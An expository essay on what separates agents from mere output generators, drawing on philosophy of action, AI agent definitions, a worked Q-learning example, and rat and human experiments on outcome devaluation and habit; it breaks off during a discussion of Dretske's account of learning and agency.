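# What distinguishes an agent from an output generator: learning from outcomes, detecting change and resolving contradictions

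## What separates acting from producing outputs

In philosophy, psychology and computer science, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People act, and so do most animals on most accounts. Many other systems are output generators, which turn inputs into outputs but not for the sake of the outputs' effects. A pocket calculator, for example, turns keystrokes into digits, but nobody thinks it does so to achieve something. Philosophers of action have long asked what an agent has that an output generator lacks, and the question became practical when software companies began to sell "AI agents".

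Any answer has to cope with cases like these:

- A rock has rolled into a drainpipe and blocks it. Water presses on the rock, and the street floods.
- A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21.
- An image classifier receives a photograph and returns the label "cat".
- A program has learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Its developers have ended the training, and it now wins with settings that no longer change.
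- A chatbot answers a question about train times.
- A hungry rat presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into its cage.

Almost everyone leaves the rock out of the class of agents, and most people let the rat in. The disagreements concern everything between.

In all six, the environment is everything outside the system that its outputs can affect and that its inputs come from. The policy is the rule the system uses to select outputs given its inputs. A thermostat's policy can be written in one line. The chess program's policy is stored in millions of numerical settings, called weights. It is a frozen policy, meaning that the program learned it in training and no longer updates it in use. An outcome is what happens in the environment as a result of an output, including any reward or penalty. Feedback is information about outcomes that comes back to the system as input.

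Feedback can change a system's next input, or it can change the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose outputs. The thermostat's heater warms the air whose temperature the thermostat then measures, so each output affects the next input. But the rule "on below 19, off above 21" stays the same for the life of the device. When the rat gets food and afterwards presses more often, the outcome has changed its policy, and only this kind of feedback is learning from outcomes. The classifier in use has neither kind, since the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next or how it labels it.

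### Acting for reasons

The standard philosophical answer explains the difference in terms of reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. If someone asks why a man's arm is going up and down, "To pump water into the house" gives his reason, while "Because of a muscle spasm" gives only a cause.

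In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson added that the reason must cause the action. By a reason he meant a desire, or some other attitude in favour of a kind of action, together with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. Anscombe did not think of reasons as causes, but most later work followed Davidson. The result is the standard theory of action, on which a movement is an action when the agent's beliefs and desires both make sense of it and cause it.

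Davidson pointed out that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. A climber holding another man on a rope may want to be rid of the weight and believe that letting go would do it, and the thought may unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. For the behaviour to be intentional, the mental states have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers still argue about what that way is.

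Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe two rivals to this theory. On the non-intentional view, someone who jumps up to dance when the music starts is acting, even without a prior plan. The hierarchical view gives special weight to the capacity to reflect on one's own desires. For example, a dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why stress makes them eat and decide to stop.

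On the standard theory, the rock, the thermostat and the classifier do not act, because they have no beliefs or desires. The rat is a harder case. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, which would mean that the rat does not act either, and that seems a serious drawback.

Daniel Dennett replaced the question of what is really inside a system with the question of how an observer can predict it. The observer can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), what the system's maker or evolution built it to do (the design stance), or what it would rationally do given the beliefs and desires the observer ascribes to it (the intentional stance). For Dennett, any system that the intentional stance reliably predicts is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs and desires. Physics is enough to predict a rock, but assuming that a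 chess program wants to win the queen works far better than inspecting its weights, even for engineers with full access to them.

But the intentional stance fits nearly anything. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of agent research, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that we want current. This description fits the switch's behaviour but is useless, because everybody already has a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore tighten the test, counting a system as an agent when its simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. They also concede that the more people know about a system, the less they need such descriptions. This is awkward for their test, because if agency depends on that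 need, the thermostat is an agent for someone who doesn't know how it works and stops being one when that person learns.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung avoids this by treating the patterns as objective. An observer uses the intentional stance to pick them out, but they exist whether or not anyone takes that stance. On that reading, whether the thermostat counts as an agent no longer depends on what the observer knows about how it works.

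### Which definitions demand learning

Engineers have mostly asked for less than philosophers. In Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce outputs. A function describes its behaviour:

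$$f: P^* \to A$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of all possible histories of what the agent has perceived, and $A$ is the set of its actions. The running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, the cleaner sucks up the dirt. Otherwise it moves to the other square.

This cleaner never learns, yet Russell and Norvig count it as an agent. They also count it as rational under certain conditions, meaning that no other agent can expect a higher score. It must earn one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, its designer must know the layout (though not where the dirt is), its sensors must be accurate, and clean squares must stay clean. If it loses a point for every move, the same cleaner does badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares until the time runs out.

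Russell and Norvig say that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for gaps and mistakes in its built-in knowledge, and that it lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. If the designer knows the environment completely, the agent "need not perceive or learn; it simply acts correctly". In their design for a learning agent, a performance element picks the actions, a critic compares results with a fixed standard, a learning element uses the critic's verdicts to alter the performance element, and a problem generator suggests experiments. Up to that point, their chapter had treated the performance element as the whole agent, so learning extends something that was already an agent.

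Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this definition is too broad. If receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that it affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because the payslips it prints do not normally alter its next input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words during typing might qualify. A thermostat and a bacterium also qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a risk of offering any definition. Poole and Mackworth's *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another AI textbook, likewise counts the thermostat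 as an agent, with preferences embedded in it.

Requiring that a system's output affect its later input separates the thermostat from the image classifier, which requiring only perception and action did not. The "own agenda" clause is less useful, since Franklin and Graesser allow a designer to install the agenda. They list learning as optional, along with mobility and personality.

Wooldridge and Jennings also leave it out of their basic notion of agency. Their four conditions are autonomy, social ability (communication with other agents), reactivity and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of goals). They explain reactivity as a timely response to changes in the environment, which could be mistaken for a response to changes in the effects of one's outputs. A thermostat responds to changes in temperature, but if an electrician mistakenly wires its switch to a cooling unit, so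 that "on" makes the room colder, it will keep the cooling on all winter. One definition of agency, stated in terms of causes, depends on responding to changes in the effects of one's outputs.

Philosophers who work on computing make the clearest demand for learning, or something close to it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give three guidelines for agenthood: interactivity (a stimulus changes the system's state), autonomy (the state can also change without a stimulus) and adaptability. Adaptability is the ability to change the "transition rules" by which the state changes, which a thermostat with a fixed rule lacks.

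All three hold only at a chosen level of abstraction, that is, relative to the features of the system that an observer decides to track. The formula $f: P^* \to A$ takes the whole history as its input, so even a rat that learns follows one unchanging function from histories to actions: "press rarely, unless pressing has brought food, in which case press often". To say that the rat's rule changed, an observer has to separate the rule from the memory it takes as input, and there may be more than one place to do that. The period tracked also matters, since the chess program's rules change constantly if the observer starts from the first day of training but never change if the observer tracks only tournament play.

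Newer proposals have not settled whether an agent must learn, either. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots and classifiers do not meet them. Learning and adaptation form a separate scale for rating systems that already qualify. But Bent does not quite keep learning out of the minimum requirements. Static expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, fail to qualify partly because they do not learn, while a standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies although it cannot improve with experience. If learning is a matter of degree among agents, the expert system's lack of it should not have counted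 against it.

Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's agents are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and they work in open environments. According to Foster, the newest agents work out a course of action after someone gives them a goal, whereas older automation carried out a procedure that a developer had fixed beforehand. The model inside the agent may be entirely frozen while this happens. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science between 1995 and 2024, and none names learning as a condition. The closest describes simulated characters that remember past days and reflect on them as they plan the next.

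The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness here means self-learning that changes the system's behaviour while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the word "may" makes this optional. The Commission also counts early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts encoded, so learning before deployment is optional too. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Act's term "AI system" is broader than "agent". A law that applied only to systems that learn in use would exempt most of what lawmakers wanted to regulate, so the definition is weak evidence about the nature of agency.

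### The wasp at the burrow

Many people feel that a system with a fixed routine is not really acting, perhaps partly because of a story about a wasp.

In the version of the story that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. She reportedly did this forty times on one occasion. Her apparent foresight turns out to be a loop. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the word to describe a fear about free will, that people might be the same with longer loops. Russell and Norvig tell the story as fact, with a caterpillar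 instead of a cricket, and conclude that the wasp cannot learn that her inborn plan is failing.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test and reported it in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times without result. He then tried another colony of the same species, where the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few rounds. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she gave up the extra check after four, four and seven rounds. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book he most likely used includes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

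The largest trial that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to fifteen different spots around the burrow in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the check all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps of a related genus go inside to turn around, so for them the "pointless" visit is a step in getting the prey in.

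The story is therefore unreliable as a report on wasps, but the corrected version doesn't show that they learn. A wasp with the fixed rule "after several interrupted checks, skip the check" would break the loop at about the right time without having learned anything. Counting repetitions can't distinguish this wasp from one that learns, so an experimenter would have to vary the conditions and see whether the wasp's later behaviour depends on what happened to her. Even the wasp of the legend may be an agent because, unlike the rock in the drainpipe, she goes to fetch the cricket wherever it lies.

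### Agency in several dimensions

Cases like the wasp tempt people to give up on a single line between acting and producing outputs. Dung does this systematically by scoring systems from low to high on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. This gives each system a profile, so sometimes there is no answer to which of two systems has more agency.

In Dung's account, minimal goal-directedness does not require learning. It means aiming for certain states in many situations and keeping to them when something interferes, as bacteria and chess engines do but pocket calculators do not. Minimal autonomy is the ability to start behaving unprompted. A high degree of autonomy does require learning because, as Russell and Norvig argued, behaviour that is all built in remains largely under the designer's control. Efficacy, the power to affect the world without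 someone else's help, does not require learning. Dung accepts the odd result that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has reduced agency because they have less efficacy.

Dung is strictest about planning. To plan, a system must be sensitive to instrumental value, the value that a state has because of what it makes possible later. The system must have learned this sensitivity, because Dung does not count hard-wired sensitivity towards agency. The chess program learned in training to give up material now for a win later, so it would pass even if its weights were frozen and it never learned again.

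Intentionality is Dung's version of the Davidsonian idea of acting for reasons. A system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung adopts an account on which a state is a belief only if the system can adjust it in light of new evidence. If this account is right, the standard theory of action implicitly requires a kind of learning, because a system whose informational states could never change would have no beliefs, and so no reasons to act on.

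Other philosophers put adaptation nearer the bottom of the scale. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* on a symposium that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held that May. One speaker, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency and included "adaptive autonomy" in the minimal level. On the same panel, Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), gave three criteria that did not include learning: a boundary between system and environment, the capacity to influence the environment, and outcomes that matter to the system itself.

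### What "an agent must learn" can mean

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because "must" has more than one sense. Someone who says an agent must be able to learn may mean that this ability is part of what an agent is, so a system without it is not an agent. This is a constitutive requirement, as is Floridi and Sanders's criterion of adaptability. One convincing example of an agent that cannot learn would refute it.

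The claim may also be about evidence. Moving the cricket tests whether the wasp is after a stocked burrow or is running through a series of steps. If a system adjusts when its routine fails, an observer has some reason to think it was pursuing a goal. This evidence can be strong and still mislead, as it would with a wasp that follows the "skip the check" rule. A system can also have a goal without ever adjusting in this way.

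The claim may instead be that a system will perform badly without learning. Russell and Norvig require rational agents to learn for this reason, but how much learning matters depends on the environment. The cleaner with two squares and a known layout loses nothing by never learning, but it would lose a great deal in a house it has no map of. A system can do something badly and still be doing it, so a proof that success requires learning would not settle whether an unsuccessful system was an agent.

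The same three readings apply to each capacity that people have proposed as the mark of an agent. The first capacity is learning from outcomes, where the system changes its policy because of what its outputs caused. The second is detecting change, which means distinguishing a lasting change in the environment from chance variation. The owner of the miswired thermostat must do this to decide whether the morning is cold or the "on" switch now cools the room. The third is resolving contradictions, which means finding and repairing conflicts among beliefs that cannot all be true, or among actions that undo one another in pursuit of the system's goals.

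## How a system learns from the results of its actions

The image classifier and the chess program had both finished learning before anyone used them, but they learned from different kinds of feedback. Developers trained the classifier with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. They trained the chess program with reinforcement learning. Nobody told the program the right move, so it had to learn from the results of its own moves, which were a new position each time and a win or a loss at the end of the game.

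*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) compares two well-known systems of these kinds. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it received a picture, gave each category a probability and then received the correct label. An algorithm then adjusted its weights to make that label more probable next time. DQN, which reached human-level scores on Atari video games in 2015, received the pixels on the screen and produced joystick moves. After each move, it received the change in the score, but not a label giving the best move.

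DQN's moves, unlike a classifier's labels, affect what it sees next. To play well, it may have to make a move that earns nothing in order to reach a screen from which it can score. Making such a move for the sake of the later reward is instrumental behaviour, and Butlin argues that learning to do this is what makes a system an agent.

A reward is much less informative than a label. It shows only how well things went and, unlike a label, doesn't show what the system should have done. Several actions usually come before a reward, so the system has to work out which of them deserve the credit, a problem researchers call credit assignment. It also has to learn about actions it has not taken, which is the problem of exploration.

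### How credit travels back

DQN's solution to credit assignment is an algorithm called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward it will collect in total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. A state is the situation the system is in. After every step the system corrects its estimate with the temporal-difference update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

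The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. $R$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ is any action available there, so $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimated value among those actions. If the episode has ended, this term is zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the action's value as estimated from this step and the old estimate.

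Suppose a system can choose between two actions. Action A gives no reward but leads to a second state, where the only available action, C, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Action B gives an immediate reward of 3 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In each trial, the system takes both routes once and updates the estimate for each step in order.

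| After trial | Estimate for A | Estimate for C | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 2.625 |

On the first trial, A's estimate stays at 0 because A brings no reward and the estimate for C is still 0 when the system updates A. C then brings a reward of 10, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 5. On the second trial, A's estimate moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5, reaching 2.25, the same as B's. By the third trial, C's estimate is 7.5, so A's moves halfway from 2.25 to 0.9 × 7.5, reaching 4.5 and overtaking B's. With enough trials, A's estimate approaches 9 and B's approaches 3.

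Credit for the reward of 10 moves back one step per trial, and the system never reviews the whole episode to determine which actions earned it. This works, but slowly. In a chain of twenty actions with a reward only at the end, the estimate for the first action would not change until the twentieth trial.

The same example shows why a system has to explore. Suppose that after the first trial it always takes the action with the higher estimate. B's estimate is 1.5 and A's is 0, so it takes B forever and earns 3 each time, although it has already collected the 10 once. A common remedy is to act at random some of the time, perhaps on one step in ten. The system loses some reward whenever the random action is a bad one, and once it has nothing left to discover, it does better without random actions.

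### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning is model-free. After three trials the system has stored a value of 4.5 for A, but it has no record that A leads to C or that C gives a reward of 10. A model-based system learns which states follow from which actions and uses this model of the environment to work out what to do.

Butlin's example of a model-based system is R-Max, an algorithm from 2002 that keeps two tables. One records which state to expect after each action, and the other records how much reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, R-Max calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action in the best one. After trying each route once, a system of this kind could work out that A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B only 3. The method needs a lot of calculation at every choice, and tables like these are only practical in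 small environments.

Model-free methods can also learn quickly. In Monte Carlo control, for example, the system waits until the episode ends, adds up the reward that followed each action, and averages these totals over many episodes. It too would put the value of A at 9 after one trial. But Monte Carlo control works only when episodes end.

Model-based and model-free systems differ more sharply when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose that after the third trial the system learns elsewhere that the outcome of C is now worth −10. A model-based system changes one entry in its reward table, recalculates A as −9, and takes B at the next opportunity. The Q-learning system can't do this, because its estimate for A changes only when it takes A. If it always picks the higher estimate, it takes A three more times and loses 10 each time. A's estimate first rises to 6.19, because the system updates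 A before it takes C, when the estimate for C is still high. The estimate for A then falls to 2.81 on the second trial and −0.98 on the third, after which the system switches to B.

### Taking the value out of an outcome

Psychologists made this comparison in rats some years before Q-learning existed. A hungry rat that presses a lever which delivers food may be pressing in order to get the food. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, so that the rat presses without expecting food.

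Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these possibilities. Their hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the others an aversion to the other food, by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, every rat got the lever back in an extinction test, in which pressing produced no food.

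The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Illness cannot explain this, since both groups had been ill and further tests showed that their aversions were about equally strong. New learning at the lever cannot explain it either, because the rats received no food during the test. Only a rat that connected pressing with that particular food had a reason to press less. Psychologists call this goal-directed control, meaning that the behaviour depends on the current value of the outcome and on the belief that the action causes it.

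In 1982 Adams reported that devaluing the food had little effect on rats with more practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less in the extinction test, as the earlier rats had, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had kept its value. After that much practice, pressing had become a habit, a learned response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

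A habit in this sense can still change. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets, and some of them then acquired an aversion to the pellets. These rats ate fewer pellets when offered them, but they pressed as much as the others in the extinction test, where pressing produced no pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less. The Q-learning system behaves the same way, because it has to take an action and receive the result before it changes its behavior.

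Dickinson argued in 1985 that a goal-directed action becomes a habit only when the animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it presses a lever and how much food it gets. The number of repetitions may therefore not be what matters, although the usual summary of this research is that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and earns food at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences getting less food when it presses less. On this view, habits should also form early if the reward depends only weakly on the rate of pressing, and Dickinson reported that they do. The dependence is weak when food becomes available once a minute on average, because pressing faster then earns hardly any more.

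Two later studies fit Dickinson's view better than an explanation based only on the number of repetitions. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that earned alcohol under a rule tying the reward to the number of presses were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi and colleagues, 2017) used a schedule based on time and tested groups of ten or eleven rats after 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. The insensitivity after 16 days looks like habit, but the insensitivity after 2 days is hard to reconcile with any account in which animals start out goal-directed and become habitual with practice.

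An animal's sensitivity to the value of an outcome can vary between actions within the same task. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which this earned them sugar solution, half of the rats immediately received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats that had become ill right after the sugar performed the second action, the one right before the reward, less than the other rats did, but performed the first just as much.

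In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and these rats also did less of the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat must taste the sugar and find that it no longer likes it before the first action is affected, while the action next to the reward responds more directly. So even goal-directed control can depend on a fresh encounter with the outcome. Unlike in habit, where pressing changes only when pressing itself turns out badly, this encounter can take place away from the task. A rat that has tasted the sugar in another setting can apply what it learned when it returns to the lever.

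### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation lowers the value of an outcome but doesn't change the connection between action and outcome. To test whether an animal tracks that connection, experimenters keep the outcome as attractive as before but also deliver it when the animal hasn't performed the action. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes this contingency degradation test as one of a battery of tests for goal-directed control.

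The measure of contingency is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

If $\Delta P$ is positive, the action makes the outcome more likely. If it is zero, the action makes no difference, and if it is negative, the animal does better by not acting.

In 1980, Hammond found a way to control both probabilities, using thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. The equipment divided the session into one-second intervals, and a press during an interval brought water with a fixed probability. Once the rats were pressing steadily, Hammond made water equally likely in intervals without a press, which reduced $\Delta P$ to zero. A press was still as likely to bring water as before, but the rats pressed much less.

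A rat that gets free water might press less because it is less thirsty and spends more time drinking, without noticing any change in how much the water depends on pressing. Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1998 by training rats on two actions that earned different rewards, then providing one of the rewards for free. Distraction or a full stomach should have reduced both actions equally, but the rats cut back more on the action whose reward they could now get without it.

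An animal can be sensitive to an outcome's value without being sensitive to contingency. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which rats with damage to parts of the hippocampal region could not adjust to a changed contingency but could still adjust to a devalued food. Contingency degradation is also a weaker test of goal-directed control than devaluation if rewards continue during the test. A model-free system could pass it by trial and error, because its estimate of the value of waiting would rise until pressing no longer looked better. Only a test without rewards, like the one Adams and Dickinson used, rules this out.

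### Practice and habit in people

Everyone has habits, but researchers have found it hard to produce one in a laboratory. For years, the only experiment that had done so through extended practice was a 2009 study of 31 participants by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do the same.

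In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an unpleasant shock to one wrist. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, against 2% for the wrist that was still connected, and the extra practice made no reliable difference. The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks, with 72 participants and up to 96 practice trials per signal, and gave much the same result. In the third, 43 people earned pictures of coins by pressing keys, until a "stock market crash" turned some of the coins into losses. They avoided these coins equally well whether they had practised the response 32 times or 160 times.

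The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. In New York, the one-day group made about 1,900 presses on average and the three-day group about 8,600. In the test without rewards, both groups pressed less for the snack they were tired of, to a similar degree.

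De Wit and colleagues interpret this cautiously. Three days of training may be too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. Most of their tasks also offered a choice of responses, and rats that have a choice during training stay goal-directed even after extensive training. People also kept pressing for the devalued snack to some extent, which could be habit, though it did not increase with practice.

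Later studies disagree about what explains this leftover pressing. Two more teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, and again the amount of training had no effect. But when they sorted participants into clusters, most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted their pressing. Both teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may well go on earning crisps to eat later.

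Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 participants, the amount of training again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted their behaviour. The devaluation had more often worked badly for those who did not, for example because they had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same relationship when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. Ineffective devaluation seems a more plausible explanation than habit, because a habit that reaches full strength in one session would hardly need repetition.

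Molinero and colleagues tested contingency instead. In the first of their three experiments, 50 students saw a shape on the screen and could press a key once per second to earn coins. During training, a press paid with probability 0.6 and waiting paid nothing. The students practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only 6, and they pressed in about 90% of the available seconds for both. In the test, a press still paid with probability 0.6, but waiting paid with probability 0.9. Pressing fell to 38% for the shape with more practice and 36% for the other. The researchers found no effect of extra practice in the other two experiments either.

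People may well form habits in such tasks but override them. In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, participants fell back on the response they had practised when they had to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had more time. Someone could therefore fail a devaluation test for at least three reasons: the habit is strong, the goal-directed control that would normally override it is weak, or the outcome never lost its value.

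These difficulties also affect the comparison with machines. Dung ranks goal-directed control as a higher level of goal-directedness than habit, and matches the two to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. Studies cited by de Wit and colleagues support the match for goal-directed control, because people who relied more on model-based learning in one task adjusted better to devaluation in another. But in the same studies, model-free learning was unrelated to performance on the devaluation test. A model-free algorithm behaves like an animal with a habit, but this is weak evidence that human habits work the same way.

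### Past learning and present sensitivity

The devaluation test also works on artificial systems, and it is easier to run on them because an engineer can switch learning off instead of withholding the reward. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated rat earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray, until the modellers changed the value of the food to −1. The simulated rat could choose actions by calculating their consequences, which was slow, or by using stored values, which was fast. Like the rats in Adams's experiment, it adjusted to the devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. Because the modellers had built in both methods, the result shows that having both would be enough to produce this pattern, but not that real rats have both.

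All the systems and animals in these experiments had learned from outcomes, and yet they differed in how they responded when an outcome lost its value. Having learned from outcomes therefore does not guarantee that a system is sensitive to them now. In the worked example, the model-based system avoids the loss of 10 altogether, and the Q-learning system suffers it three times before it switches. If the developers had frozen the Q-learning system's estimates after the third trial, it would take A and lose 10 every time, for as long as it ran. Its preference for A would still be the product of learning from rewards. (Language models, whose behaviour can change with their input while their weights stay fixed, are a more complicated case.)

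A system can also be sensitive without learning. A car's navigation system that uses a map from its manufacturer has learned nothing from any journey, but it calculates a new route at once when the driver changes the destination.

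## Whether an agent must have learned

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later articles that having learned is a necessary part of being an agent. He would have denied that a car's navigation system acts, however well it guides the driver around a traffic jam, because none of its behaviour comes from learning.

### Dretske's argument

Dretske started from a puzzle about whether the meaning of a belief affects what people do. Someone walks to the kitchen because they want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge, but also because their nervous system sends signals to their muscles. If biology can explain every movement, the belief may be a brain state that causes the walking while its meaning makes no difference. Dretske compares this to a soprano whose high note shatters a glass, where the meaning of the words she sings has no effect on the glass.

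Dretske's solution was to separate two questions about causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The rising temperature is what Dretske called the triggering cause. It bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The structuring cause explains why the trigger has this effect rather than another. The owner may have connected the thermostat to the door, for example, to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske argued that meaning acts as a structuring cause.

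He built meaning out of something simpler, which he called indication. One state of affairs indicates another if the two are reliably correlated. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anybody looks at it. Now take a rat in a cage where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on:

1. When the light is on, the rat's visual system enters a certain state, C. So C indicates the light, but at first it doesn't make the rat press.
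2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. Over many trials, C comes to cause pressing.
4. C gained this control because it indicates the light. A brain state that came and went regardless of the light would not have been present at the right times.
5. C now has the function of indicating the light. Dretske counted it as a simple belief that the light is on, and what it means is part of the reason why the rat presses.

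For Dretske, an output is an action only if an internal state causes it through a connection that learning set up in this way. The thermostat fails this test because it never learned anything. Its metal strip indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected the strip to the heater for that reason, but it is the engineer's beliefs and purposes that explain the connection.

The scarlet gilia, a North American wildflower, is a harder case because nobody designed it. Its flowers turn from red to white at the height of summer, around the time that hummingbirds, which prefer red, leave and hawkmoths take over pollination. Some state inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change. Plants with such a state left more offspring, so the state seems to control the colour because it indicates the season.

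Dretske replied that natural selection explains why there are plants like this, but not why a particular plant changes colour. He drew on a comparison by the philosopher Elliott Sober. If a class admits only children who can already read at a certain level, the admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any one child came to read. By contrast, the rat's own history of rewards explains why this rat presses.

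Lockery and Stich checked this account against what biologists knew about conditioning and found that it fitted well, but they thought it a poor model of human belief. One difficulty is that a person can act on a belief formed a minute ago, such as that the last beer is behind the milk, when no reward has ever connected that belief with any movement.

### Evolution and design as alternatives

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske had no good reason to single out learning. As Butlin reports it, evolution or a designer could also produce an internal state that indicates something and causes the appropriate behaviour.

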